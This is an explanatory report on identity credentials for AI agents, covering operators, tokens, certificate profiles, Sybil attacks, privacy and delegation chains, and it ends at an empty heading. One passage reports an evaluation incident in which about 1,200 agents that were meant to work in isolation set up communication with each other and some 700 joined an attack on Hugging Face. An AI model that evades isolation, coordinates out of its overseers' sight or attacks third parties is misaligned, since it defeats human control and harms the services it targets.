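# Digital identity for AI agents: credentials, operators, transaction limits and remote deactivation

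## What is a digital identity for an AI agent, and what is it meant to do?

A digital identity for an AI agent is a record that lets other parties check which agent is acting, on whose behalf and within what limits. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering goods or paying an invoice, without a person approving each one. The identity is usually a credential, which is data about the agent that an issuer digitally signs and hands out. A relying party, such as a shop or a bank, checks the credential and decides whether to deal with the agent. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The principal and operator may be the same.

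Similar identifiers exist for many things that cannot themselves be held responsible. Aircraft have tail numbers and cars have number plates, which an investigator can use to find a record and usually a person. Many AI agents have no such identifier and work through the accounts of the people who set them up. This causes little trouble when an agent is summarising documents, but more when it is spending money.

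### A purchasing agent with €500 a week

Suppose the owner of a small firm sets up an agent to reorder packaging and office supplies, and allows it to spend €500 a week. The firm is the agent's principal and, because it runs the agent itself, also its operator.

The quickest way to put the agent to work is to give it the owner's password for a supplier's website, where the firm keeps its payment card on file. The agent logs in, fills a basket and pays. One week it misreads a stock sheet and orders €1,900 of toner. The supplier sees an order from a regular customer with the right password and a working card, and ships it. The €500 limit exists only in the owner's instructions to the agent, which the supplier has never seen. To stop the agent, the owner has to change the password, which also locks out her bookkeeper.

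Some suppliers also offer an API, an interface that lets a customer's software place orders without using the website. The software sends an API key, a long secret string, with each request. If the firm's stock-counting program already has a key, the owner may let the agent use the same one. The supplier can then tell that one of the firm's programs sent the order, but not which one, and cancelling the key cuts off both programs.

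The same thing happens inside larger companies. Nudge Security, a security vendor, examined data from its own customers and found that agents often use the access of the employee who built them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database. The agent can reach whatever the manager can, the logs show the manager instead of the agent, and the access may stay the same after the manager changes roles. One vendor's customers are not a representative sample of firms, but the way agents inherit access does not depend on which firms were sampled.

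*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this practice impersonation and argues for delegation instead. Under delegation, a user grants the agent part of her authority, and the agent proves what authority it has been given while remaining distinguishable from her.

### Four questions

The toner order went wrong in several ways at once, and it helps to take them separately.

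| Question | Usual name | What the shop would need to know | What the owner's password tells it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Identification | The firm's supplies agent, and no other program | Only the owner's account |
| Can it prove it? | Authentication | That the order really comes from that agent | That the sender knows the password |
| What may it do? | Authorisation | Buy supplies for up to €500 a week | Whatever the owner may do |
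| Who answers for it? | Accountability | The firm, as operator | The account holder, with no record of the agent's part |

Identification, authentication, authorisation and accountability are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. An agent can identify itself by putting its name in every request it sends, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that any attacker could copy the name. A shop that has authenticated the agent still does not know whether it may spend €1,900. A prepaid voucher code authorises a purchase, but the shop can accept it without knowing who would be responsible for a fraudulent order.

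When an agent acts for someone, South separates the check that the agent software is what it claims to be from the check that a real user has delegated something to it. Neither check establishes how the agent will behave. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity*. This is a large part of the reason to write limits down where someone other than the agent can enforce them.

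AI agents are not legal entities, so nobody can sue or fine one. To provide accountability, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only when, for instance, a court case requires it.

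### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most proposals answer these questions with tools that already protect websites and bank logins. The basic tool is a key pair, two linked pieces of data that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one would take today's computers impractically long.

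A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a message and a private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the matching public key can check whether that private key produced the signature for exactly that message. If the agent signs an order for €84 and somebody changes the figure to €840, the check fails. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the private key signed the order, but it does not hide the message or show that the order is sensible.

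An attacker could copy an old signed message and send it again. To guard against this, the shop can send the agent a random number to sign immediately. A valid signature is called proof of possession because it shows that the agent currently holds the private key. The agent never sends the key, whereas it would have to send a password at each login, and anyone who intercepted the password could use it afterwards.

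The shop still needs to know whose public key it has, and a certificate provides this information. An issuer lists the public key, its holder's name and an expiry date in the certificate, then signs it with the issuer's own private key. A shop that already trusts the issuer can check this signature by itself. Web browsers do the same whenever they open a secure website. If the holder's private key leaks before the expiry date, the issuer has to withdraw the certificate early, or "revoke" it, so that relying parties refuse it. A credential for the purchasing agent could have the same structure and contain the agent's identifier and public key, the firm's name as operator, the €500 limit and an expiry date.

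An access token has a narrower purpose, which is to let an agent take certain actions for a set period, such as placing orders with a supplier for 30 days. The owner logs in to the supplier's website and clicks "allow", and the supplier's system gives the agent the token, a string of characters. The agent never sees the password, and the owner can cancel the token without changing anything else. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow access" buttons on the web, works this way.

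Tokens have two weaknesses that matter for agents. First, many are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. According to Help Net Security, in 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft, and used them to pull data from hundreds of companies' accounts with the software firm Salesforce. Second, a token belongs to one service. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across services, or connect a sub-agent (an agent that another agent created) to its creator. A separate token would solve much of the firm's problem at one supplier, but the owner would have to set up, watch and if necessary cancel another one at every other supplier.

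### How a card payment travels

When the purchasing agent pays by card, the money moves through a system that long predates AI agents and has five main parties. The cardholder is the firm. The card issuer is the bank that gave the firm its card. The merchant is the shop, and the merchant's bank, which the industry calls the acquirer, accepts card payments on the shop's behalf. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules. An order for €84 goes through three stages:

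1. **Authorisation.** The shop sends the card details and the amount to its bank, which forwards them through the network to the card issuer. The card issuer checks that the card is valid, that the firm has enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. Its approval or refusal returns by the same route, normally within seconds. No money has moved yet, although the card issuer sets €84 aside.
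2. **Clearing.** The shop submits the final amount, often when it ships the goods. The network passes the details to the card issuer and works out what each bank owes.
3. **Settlement.** The card issuer pays the merchant's bank by way of the network, usually a day or more after the purchase. The merchant's bank credits the shop, less fees, and the card issuer charges the firm.

The word "authorisation" therefore has two meanings in this field. In the four questions, it means what the agent may do. In card payments, it means the card issuer's approval of one payment. The issuer can easily approve a payment that the agent had no authority to make, as happened with the €1,900 of toner. In a conventional card transaction, the issuer receives the card details, the merchant and the amount, but not the owner's instructions or whether she or her software clicked the button. The shop knows what is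 in the basket but not what the firm has spent elsewhere that week. The order of the stages also matters, because blocking a card does not reverse a payment that the issuer has already approved.

### Where the idea came from

The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues proposes an ID for each running AI system. The ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance of a system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The attributes can be any information about that instance, such as safety certifications, past incidents or the IDs of the agents that created it. A shop can rely on such an ID only if the ID arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the agent that presents it. Existing encryption and signatures can help with all three requirements. The paper sets aside the question of whether the ID's author deserves trust.

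In one of their hypothetical cases, which is close to the toner order, an agent that makes recommendations across many websites malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. Any one site can cancel the agent's API token, but the agent can still move on to new sites. If every site had received the same ID, each could report it to the company that runs the agent, which could then match the reports, find the agent and shut it down. The authors concede that the company might not respond.

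They thought an ID requirement might make sense in only a few settings, including large financial transactions. They recommended limited experiments in which agents without IDs would keep their access to services, perhaps with a cap on how often they could use them. Users could lend an ID to somebody else, and records of an agent's dealings could expose the person behind it.

The 2025 paper placed IDs within "agent infrastructure", a wider set of systems outside the agent that shape its dealings with others, much as traffic lights and speed cameras work alongside driver training. The set also includes identity binding, certification and ways of undoing an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues also noted that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first firms to adopt one gain little.

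In 2025 the idea moved into payments, as Visa, Mastercard and Google announced schemes for purchases by agents. Otsuka and colleagues list several government efforts, including a governance framework for agents that Singapore published in January 2026, a US initiative on agent standards from February 2026, and a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST that offers no guidance on implementation. Estonia has its own plan for agent identities. One proposal would use access to payments as a kill switch, a control built in advance that can end an agent's ability to transact. Of the ten standards, regulations and guidelines that Otsuka and colleagues evaluated, none covered the whole life of an agent's identity. Authentication was the most mature part, and none addressed authority that passes through a chain of several agents.

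### How agents log in now

Practice lags behind the proposals. Postman, which sells a platform for building and managing APIs, asked 8,953 developers, architects and executives about agents for its 2026 industry survey. ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, a Japanese article on the results, reports that 25.1% of organisations had agents calling APIs in live use. On credentials and identity for agents, 39.7% had not started. Another 30.1% let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, as the firm in the example does with its stock-counting program, and 22.1% left credentials in environment variables or settings files. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) adds that about a third had given every agent its own identity, and that 9% had a process for retiring one.

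Postman has a commercial interest in these answers. In September 2026 it released Passport, which, according to Help Net Security's *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials* (2026), keeps the real credentials away from agents and lets a company revoke access in seconds. Better organisation does not seem to solve the problem. Companies that design the API before the software around it are more likely to keep a list of their agents and to name an owner for each. Yet Help Net Security reports that 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of other companies. The 43.2% figure is uncertain, because ITmedia gives it as the share of these companies with agents in live use, and one of the two outlets may have misread a table.

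Other surveys had similar findings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, an identity software company, found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents, and 43% a username and password. The estimated share of organisations that give agents their own identity is a third in Postman's survey, 21.9% in an earlier survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, and 17% in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). The exact share is uncertain because the surveys asked different people different questions, and Gravitee too sells software for managing agents, but it is a minority in all three. Of the 900 senior technology leaders Gravitee surveyed in the US and UK, 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, and 6% said they could do so within an hour.

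## What does a unique credential identify when software can be copied?

A number plate belongs to one car, but an AI agent consists largely of files, which can be copied. The owner of the small firm can start a second copy of her purchasing agent on another computer in seconds. If both copies hold the same private key, both produce valid signatures and a shop cannot tell them apart. Somebody therefore has to decide what a credential identifies before an issuer can promise that it is unique.

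### Model, agent, instance or task

A unique credential could identify the model, which is the trained AI system that thousands of firms may rent from the same developer. It could also identify the configured agent, which is the model plus its instructions and the tools it may use. More narrowly, it could identify a running instance, which is one execution of that agent on one computer, or a single task, such as reordering 40 boxes of paper. Otsuka and colleagues use nearly the same categories, but replace the task with a "delegated" identity. This is the authority a person has granted, and a model, an agent or an instance can carry it.

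The choice matters a great deal when the software is copied or changed, but little while one agent runs on one computer.

| What the credential names | The agent is copied 1,000 times | Its model is updated overnight | It starts sub-agents | Two firms run identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One identifier for all copies | New identifier | Same identifier, if they use the same model | Same identifier for both firms |
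| Configured agent | One identifier for all copies | New if computed from the software, unchanged if assigned as a name | New identifier, if their instructions or tools differ | Same, unless it includes the firm's name |
| Running instance | 1,000 identifiers | New identifier if the agent restarts | One for each sub-agent | Different |
| Task | Same for all copies working on one order | Unchanged until the task ends | Same, if the agent passes it on with the work | Different |

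Copying matters most where money is involved. Suppose the agent runs as a thousand copies that compare prices at different suppliers (the numbers for this agent are illustrative throughout). If each copy has its own credential with a €500 weekly limit, the firm has authorised €500,000 a week. If all the copies share one credential, the limit can stay at €500, but nobody can tell from the credential which copy placed a bad order. The firm therefore has to tie the spending limit to an identifier that all the copies share, and record each order under an identifier unique to the copy that placed it.

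Investigators face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation set up a way to communicate with each other. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If all 1,200 had shared one identifier, investigators could not have used it to tell which agents took part.

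An issuer can compute an agent's identifier from the software itself by running the model file and the instructions through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does. Every model update or corrected typing error in the instructions then gives the agent a new identity, and the firm needs a new credential before the agent can order anything. A firm that rents its model over the internet cannot compute the hash because it never has the file. The issuer can instead assign a name, such as "supplies agent", that stays the same after an update, but the shop then sees a familiar name on software that may behave differently from the day before. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for a related risk, in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same.

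*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) calls for both a hash of the model and a record of how the agent performs over time. If somebody secretly swaps the model, the agent's behaviour should stop matching the model it has declared. This check can only be statistical, because a model's outputs vary, and an agent still running its declared model could fail it during a period of unusual behaviour.

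Sub-agents and identical agents are easier to handle in principle. A sub-agent needs its own identifier, so that its actions can be distinguished from its parent's, and a record of its parent, to show whose authority it had. If two firms install the same purchasing agent from the same vendor, the two agents have the same model, instructions and tools. Only the operator distinguishes them, so the identity must include the operator's name.

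None of the four levels is enough for every case. For the small firm, it would be most useful to give the agent a lasting name under a named operator and to log a separate identifier for each instance. The spending limit and any revocation would apply to the lasting name.

### The debate at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has been debating how to distinguish a piece of software from its running instances. OAuth gives each registered application a client identifier. A company that hosts agents typically registers once and runs all its customers' agents under that identifier. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that every agent session then appears to the receiving service as the same client. McGuinness's blog post *client instances are actors not new clients* gives the example of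 a hosted planning agent that uses a valid token to copy out customer records, within the permissions a user granted. The victim can tell from the client identifier which application was responsible, but not which of its running processes copied the records.

McGuinness proposes an extra identifier for each running instance. An "attester", usually the hosting company's control software, creates and vouches for the identifier, which must be unique and never reassigned to another instance. The identifier does not depend on the agent's key, so the agent can replace the key and keep its history. If the company changes the main model behind an instance, the attester has to issue fresh evidence before the instance can obtain more tokens. A sub-agent presents its own evidence, and its token lists the agents above it, so a compromised agent cannot hide by starting another one.

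All of this depends on the attester's discipline. The server that issues tokens can check the attester's signature, but it cannot detect whether the company changed the model without disclosing it or gave one identifier to a whole pool of instances. When a company attests its own agents, a shop must rely on the company's own claims. Some of this technology is nevertheless reaching the market. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that Amazon's cloud business has released a preview that distinguishes agents sharing one set of access rights and attributes each action to the agent that took it.

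At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the working groups on OAuth and on workload identity (the identity of running programs) discussed this question in a joint session. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, identity consultant Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion of the assumptions behind client identifiers and concedes that the field has often been imprecise about whether they identify a piece of software or one instance of it. Flanagan also questions how much a service needs to know. Knowing which software is making a request does little to help a service decide whether to grant it, and the service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it that authority.

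Others doubt that agents need many new standards. Minutes of the workload group's June session (IETF, 2026) record the argument that agents are simply workloads and that the group should look for the few pieces missing from existing standards. Many proposals already exist. According to OAuth minutes from the same month (IETF, 2026), a participant, George Fletcher, had the AI model Claude search for drafts on agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months. Few of them may be adopted. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) points out that discussion in a working group does not make a proposal a standard.

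### One certificate, field by field

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) shows what a complete credential for an agent might contain. The draft adds a block of data called AgentIdentity to X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. The third revision, dated July 2026, is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard, and expires in January 2027.

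The new block adds nine fields to the usual name, public key and dates. The last column shows how the small firm might fill them in.

| Field | What it records | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The format of the block | 1 |
| Owner organisation | Who owns the agent and answers for it | The firm |
| Capabilities | Named actions the agent may take | search_suppliers, purchase |
| Trust level | The most authority the agent may exercise, from 0 to 4 | 3 |
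| Delegation depth | How many generations of sub-agents may follow | 0 |
| Platform | The system that manages the agent | The firm's software provider |
| Agent class | A broad category of work | 9 (procurement) |
| Kill-switch address | Where to send an order to halt the agent | An address at the provider |
| Signing-key hash | The fingerprint of a separate key for signing messages | Left empty |

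The *owner organisation* is roughly the operator. The issuer must check that the request came from a platform acting for that organisation, and that the organisation controls the internet domain included in the agent's name. The draft also recommends checking the organisation's identity but does not require it.

*Capabilities* are single words or short phrases such as "pay" or "send_message". The issuer checks only that they follow the spelling rules, and the platform and the shop decide what they mean. If a shop's system calls the action "order", somebody has to decide whether the capability "purchase" covers it. An empty list lets the agent do anything its trust level permits, though the draft advises against using an empty list in live use.

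The *trust level* limits what an agent may do. An agent at level 0 may only observe, for instance by reading or listing data. Level 1 adds searching and summarising, and level 2 adds actions that change something, such as updating a record or sending a message. Payments and purchases start at level 3, which requires the owner organisation's explicit authorisation. Level 4 covers irreversible or high-impact actions, including deletions and "large" payments, and a person must approve each of them. The shop has to check both the level and the capabilities. A shop that followed these rules would refuse orders from the agent in the draft's own example, a Samsung procurement agent with the capability "purchase" at level 2.

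*Delegation depth* limits how many times authority can be passed on. An agent with a depth of 2 may start a sub-agent with a depth of at most 1, which may start another with a depth of 0, which can't start any. No sub-agent may have a higher trust level than its parent or a capability its parent lacks. These rules don't limit how many sub-agents a parent can start, so it could start a thousand that may each make purchases. The shop should also check every link in the chain, but none of the nine fields identifies the parent. The draft suggests that the platform could keep a separate ledger, and reserves a number for a future extension that records the chain.

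The certificate's lifetime depends on the agent's job. Sharif suggests 1 to 24 hours for an agent that does one task, 7 to 30 days for one tied to a session, and 90 to 365 days for one that runs continuously, as the purchasing agent does. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen key, but the firm has to renew the certificate more often.

No field holds a spending amount, so the certificate could show a supplier that the agent may buy things, but not that it may spend €500 a week. The €1,900 toner order would pass every check in the draft. "Large payment" has no figure either. The block also doesn't record which model the agent runs or which instance is presenting the certificate, so the certificate would remain valid after an overnight update, and a thousand copies of the agent could use it if they shared the key.

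Software that does not recognise the AgentIdentity block ignores it and accepts the certificate as an ordinary one. Websites therefore do not need an upgrade, but an older shop system would not read the restrictions. A smaller problem is that the draft assigns the block two different code numbers, so programs that used different numbers would not find each other's data.

### SPIFFE and decentralised identifiers

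The agent's name inside Sharif's certificate, which might read "spiffe://firm.example/agent/supplies", comes from SPIFFE, a standard that companies use to identify their own running programs. When a program starts, an identity service checks where it is running, such as the machine and cloud account. If these match what the company has registered, the service gives the program a short-lived certificate or token, so nobody has to store a password in it. The method suits large numbers of agents because the service can tell thousands of running instances apart without anyone enrolling them individually. Otsuka and colleagues rate it the most mature option for authentication, but observe that it "authenticates the container and not the content". Ramil and colleagues likewise note that SPIFFE does not check the model. A SPIFFE name is also only as trustworthy as the identity service that issued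 it, and a supplier that has never dealt with the firm has no particular reason to trust the firm's identity service.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) need no central issuer. In Ramil and colleagues' version, the agent's software generates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key. Anyone can look up the identifier to find a document containing the public key, often on a blockchain, and then ask the agent for a fresh signature. They argue that a central registrar would suit agents badly, since agents are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. A DID proves that the same key holder has come back, but it does not establish who that is until an issuer the shop trusts signs a statement about the holder. When the OAuth group discussed a new credential format in July 2025, participants objected that DIDs would make it more complex and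 confusing, and one considered X.509 perfectly good, according to minutes from the IETF (2025).

### A thousand identities under one operator

A computer can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, so a thousand unique DIDs cost almost nothing. Uniqueness guarantees that two agents do not share an identifier, but it does not limit how many identifiers one operator can hold. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to pass for many parties. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost.

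If a supplier takes €20 off the first order from each new agent, an operator with a thousand agents can collect €20,000 in discounts. The operator can use the same method to get around a limit of three free requests per agent per hour, or to inflate a reputation score that counts how many agents have praised a seller. Requiring certificates would slow the operator down, but would not prevent this if the issuer gives a new certificate to any agent that requests one.

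One remedy is to charge for each identity. The attack is profitable as long as each identity brings in more than it costs, so a €25 fee would protect a €20 discount but not a €100 one. Honest users would also pay the fee, and the small firm would owe €25,000 if it ran a thousand instances to compare prices. A deposit that the operator gets back unless the agent commits fraud is fairer, although it still ties up money. Ramil and colleagues propose something similar, with collateral committed before an agent acts.

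The other remedy is to verify each agent's operator and count agents by operator. The supplier then gives its discount once per firm, however many agents the firm runs, and a weekly limit can apply to the firm's total spending. Counting burdens honest operators less than a fee does, but it works only as well as the verification. A fraudster can register shell companies, though this takes more time and money than generating keys. The count also has to cover every issuer, because if five issuers each allow a firm 20 agents without consulting one another, the firm can have 100. McGuinness recommends a more modest limit on how quickly one account can create new instances, which helps only where accounts are hard to obtain.

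I would put more weight on counting than on fees for payments, where banks already have to identify their business customers.

 Either way, whoever keeps the count has to know which agents belong together, and that knowledge has uses besides preventing fraud.

### What shops could learn from a lasting identifier

If the purchasing agent shows the same identifier everywhere, shops can compare their records or sell them to a data broker that compares them. A packaging supplier could learn which rivals the firm has asked for quotes and how much it buys from them. The exposure is worse for a private person. Flanagan imagines somebody who tells an agent to find a flight that allows for a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her browsing history would show only that she had visited some airline websites, but the agent's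 requests could reveal why she visited them.

The vendor Indicio, which promotes credentials that bind an agent to a verified person, objects to giving each agent a single key, as Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports. Sites that all see the same key can track where the agent's user travels. If shops consult a central list before each sale, the company running the list can track the user instead, because it sees every booking. McGuinness warns that even an instance identifier links everything the instance does, and advises hosting companies to end an instance when its task or session ends.

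Accountability, however, depends on knowing which agent acted. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Her own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the request, and she cannot tell which one made the mistake. Under the proposal, each party keeps its own records, and a shared trace identifier travels with the request so that an auditor can combine the records later. The request also carries the identity of the acting agent and, where applicable, of whoever it acts for. The history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows that the IETF turned down a request for an exploratory session on the subject in July. Such a session did take place at the November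 meeting. It left Flanagan worried that information exchanged to establish trust in agents could let services connect one person's activities across different parts of her life.

An auditor needs those connections far more often than a shop does, and several techniques try to give them to one without the other.

The simplest technique is *a different identifier for each relying party*. The agent's software combines a secret with the shop's name and runs the result through a one-way function. The paper supplier always sees one identifier and the toner supplier always sees another, and neither can work out the other's. Each shop can still recognise a returning customer or block a troublesome one, but the shops can no longer warn each other, which was the main attraction of the common ID that Chan and colleagues proposed. To restore that ability, an issuer or another intermediary has to keep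 a record linking the identifiers, which a court may order it to disclose or a thief may steal. The technique also protects privacy less for purchases than for browsing, because the shops can match the orders without an identifier if both go to the same warehouse on the same card.

*Selective disclosure* lets the agent show part of a credential. Suppose the credential states the firm's name, its line of business and the agent's limit of €500 a week. The issuer adds a random value, called a salt, to each statement, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. To prove its limit, the agent shows the shop the signed list, the statement "€500 a week" and that statement's salt. The shop computes the hash and finds it on the list. The other statements stay hidden, and without their salts the shop can't discover the firm's name by hashing likely names until one matches. Minutes from the IETF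 (2024) describe SD-JWT, a credential format, as the signing of salted hashes.

But the signed list is the same at every shop, so it works as an identifier. To avoid that, the issuer can supply a batch of single-use credentials, each with new salts and a new key. An agent that places 50 orders a week would need 50 credentials a week, and a revocation would have to cover every unused one. A shop that never learned the firm's name would also have to go through the issuer to trace a bad order.

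*Zero-knowledge proofs* hide more. They let the agent convince a shop that it holds a valid credential from an approved issuer, with a limit of at least €84, without revealing the credential or the exact limit. Each proof looks different, so shops cannot match them by comparing records. This also makes fraud harder to trace, and in the strictest designs nobody can connect a fraudulent order with the firm. Designers can deliberately give up some of this privacy. A proof can include a tag that one credential can produce only once per shop, which would expose a second claim to the new-customer discount. It can also include the firm's name in encrypted form, which a court-appointed body can decrypt, but everyone then has to trust that body to do so only when it should.

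None of these proofs can show how much of the €500 the agent has already spent. The limit written into a credential does not fall as the agent spends, so whoever enforces the weekly total has to connect the week's purchases. If the agent pays with one card, the card issuer could do this instead of the suppliers, because it already sees every payment. Each supplier would still see an identifier that the others would not recognize.

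## How is an agent tied to someone who answers for it?

A supplier that knows which agent ordered €1,900 of toner still needs a person or company to bill. People often call that party the agent's owner, but "owner" covers several roles that different parties can hold.

### Five roles behind the word "owner"

An agent has a developer, who built it, as well as an operator and a principal. Another party may control the private key the agent signs with. The beneficiary receives what the agent buys.

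The small firm runs the agent, sets its limit, keeps its key and uses the paper the agent orders, so it fills every role except developer. When companies hire each other, the roles are divided among them. Suppose a school pays a facilities company to look after its building and buy the supplies. The facilities company buys in its own name but has a procurement service place the orders. The procurement service runs a purchasing agent licensed from a software company, and a cloud provider stores the agent's private key and signs with it on request.

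| Role | Who holds it | What that party controls | How it could cause a bad order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Software company | How the agent works | A fault makes the agent read "box" as "pallet" |
| Operator | Procurement service | The agent's instructions, and whether it runs | Connects the agent to an old stock list |
| Principal | Facilities company | What the agent may buy | Types a limit of €5,000 instead of €500 |
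| Controller of the keys | Cloud provider | Whether the agent can sign | Lets an intruder use the key |
| Beneficiary | School | What it asks for | Requests cartridges for a printer it has scrapped |

If the school receives 40 cartridges that it cannot use, any of the five may be at fault, but a record with a single "owner" field would name only one of them. Saucier, in *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, criticises the word "user" for the same reason. In his example of a procurement agent, a company controls the agent's identifier, one of its departments runs the agent, and a client may benefit from the purchase. A log entry that reads "the user authorised the app" does not distinguish these roles. Saucier accepts that the roles can be merged in simple cases. He leaves out the developer, whom GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) includes alongside the company that provides the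 agent and the customer who uses it.

A supplier mainly needs the names of the operator, which can stop the agent and has its logs, and the principal, which normally owes the money. In the school's case, the supplier would call the procurement service to halt the orders and would invoice the facilities company. The developer's name matters less for a single order, but it would help an investigator who finds the same fault at 50 firms.

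### From the company register to the payment

The small firm could tie its agent to itself in five steps. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

1. **Verify the operator.** An issuer, perhaps the firm's bank, looks the firm up in the company register, checks the owner's identity document and confirms that she may sign for the firm. All three checks matter, because a real person can falsely claim to represent a real company.
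2. **Issue the agent's credential.** The agent's software generates a key pair, and the firm signs a request that contains the public key. Once the agent has proved possession of the private key, the issuer signs a credential that lists the agent's identifier, its public key and the firm as operator. Without the firm's signature on the request, a stranger could register an agent in the firm's name.
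3. **Record the delegation.** The firm signs a mandate, a statement of what the agent may buy, for whom and up to what limit. It might cover office and packaging supplies, up to €500 a week, until 31 December, and allow the agent to use sub-agents. If the mandate is separate from the credential, the firm can change the limit without giving the agent a new identity.
4. **Pass on narrower authority.** The agent starts a sub-agent to buy paper and signs a smaller mandate for it, which covers paper only, up to €120, from two named suppliers, until midnight. A supplier that receives both mandates can work out the sub-agent's real authority from their overlap, which means the lowest amount, the shortest list of goods and the earliest expiry.
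5. **Reconstruct the chain.** After a disputed payment, an investigator finds the matching order and checks its signature against the sub-agent's public key. She follows the sub-agent's mandate to the purchasing agent and the purchasing agent's mandate to the firm, whose verified name is in the issuer's records.

The overlap rule does not cap what sub-agents can spend in total, so three sub-agents with limits of €300 each could spend €900 under a parent with a limit of €500. The limits of an agent's copies add up in the same way.

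Reconstruction also depends on old records. If the firm withdrew the mandate on Tuesday, an order from Monday may still have been valid, so the investigator needs to know what authority the agent had when it placed the order. The parties must therefore keep dated copies of mandates and withdrawals after the agent is gone. Even a complete chain shows only who granted what to whom. To find out why the agent ordered 40 cartridges, the investigator also needs its instructions and the stock sheet it read.

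In larger companies, the person who signs the mandate may later lose authority. Suppose a purchasing manager who may approve €10,000 gives an agent a limit of €5,000, and the company then cuts her limit to €1,000. The signature on the agent's mandate remains valid. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that would catch the problem by checking the agent's authority, each time somebody relies on it, against the company's current record of who may approve what. The same record governs the company's human staff.

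Step one is usually the slowest, because it involves documents and people. US regulators have made part of it easier. On 8 September 2026, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, and four other regulators issued a joint statement permitting banks to accept verifiable credentials when they check a customer's identity, Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports. Verifiable credentials are credentials in a common standard format. The change could help a bank identify the firm behind an agent more cheaply, but the bank would not learn from this what the agent may do.

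### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

When the agent logs in to a supplier's website, the supplier needs a compact version of this chain. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the supplier should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

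One proposal extends OAuth, the standard behind "allow access" prompts, and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The user issues a signed credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, what the agent may do and in which context, and information about the user. Because the credential builds on existing logins, a supplier would not have to replace its whole system.

OAuth token exchange, an extension the IETF published in 2020, lets one token name both a *subject*, the person whose authority is in use, and an *actor*, the party using it. The token for a toner order would name the firm's owner as subject and the supplies agent as actor. The supplier's log would show that the agent placed the order for the owner, and the supplier could block the agent without blocking her or the bookkeeper.

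If the agent hands the order to a sub-agent, the sub-agent becomes the actor, and the token can keep the earlier agent's name nested inside the new entry. Under the standard, services base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The nested names help an investigator but do not keep a sub-agent within its parent's limits, so the server that issues the new token has to narrow the permissions.

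South and colleagues also want a credential to describe what an agent cannot do. They imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with her ordinary login. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in a patient's file, but the agent reads only text and ignores a specialist's video. The physician overlooks the agent's standard caveat that it did not use all the information, and she may choose the wrong treatment. If the credential had described this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person watch the video.

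The link to the user is the weak point. South and colleagues would let the credential point to an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account inside a company. An email address created this morning meets the formal requirement, but it leaves a supplier with nobody to pursue for €1,900. For payments, the subject of the token should be someone whose identity a bank or other issuer has checked.

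### An identifier for companies

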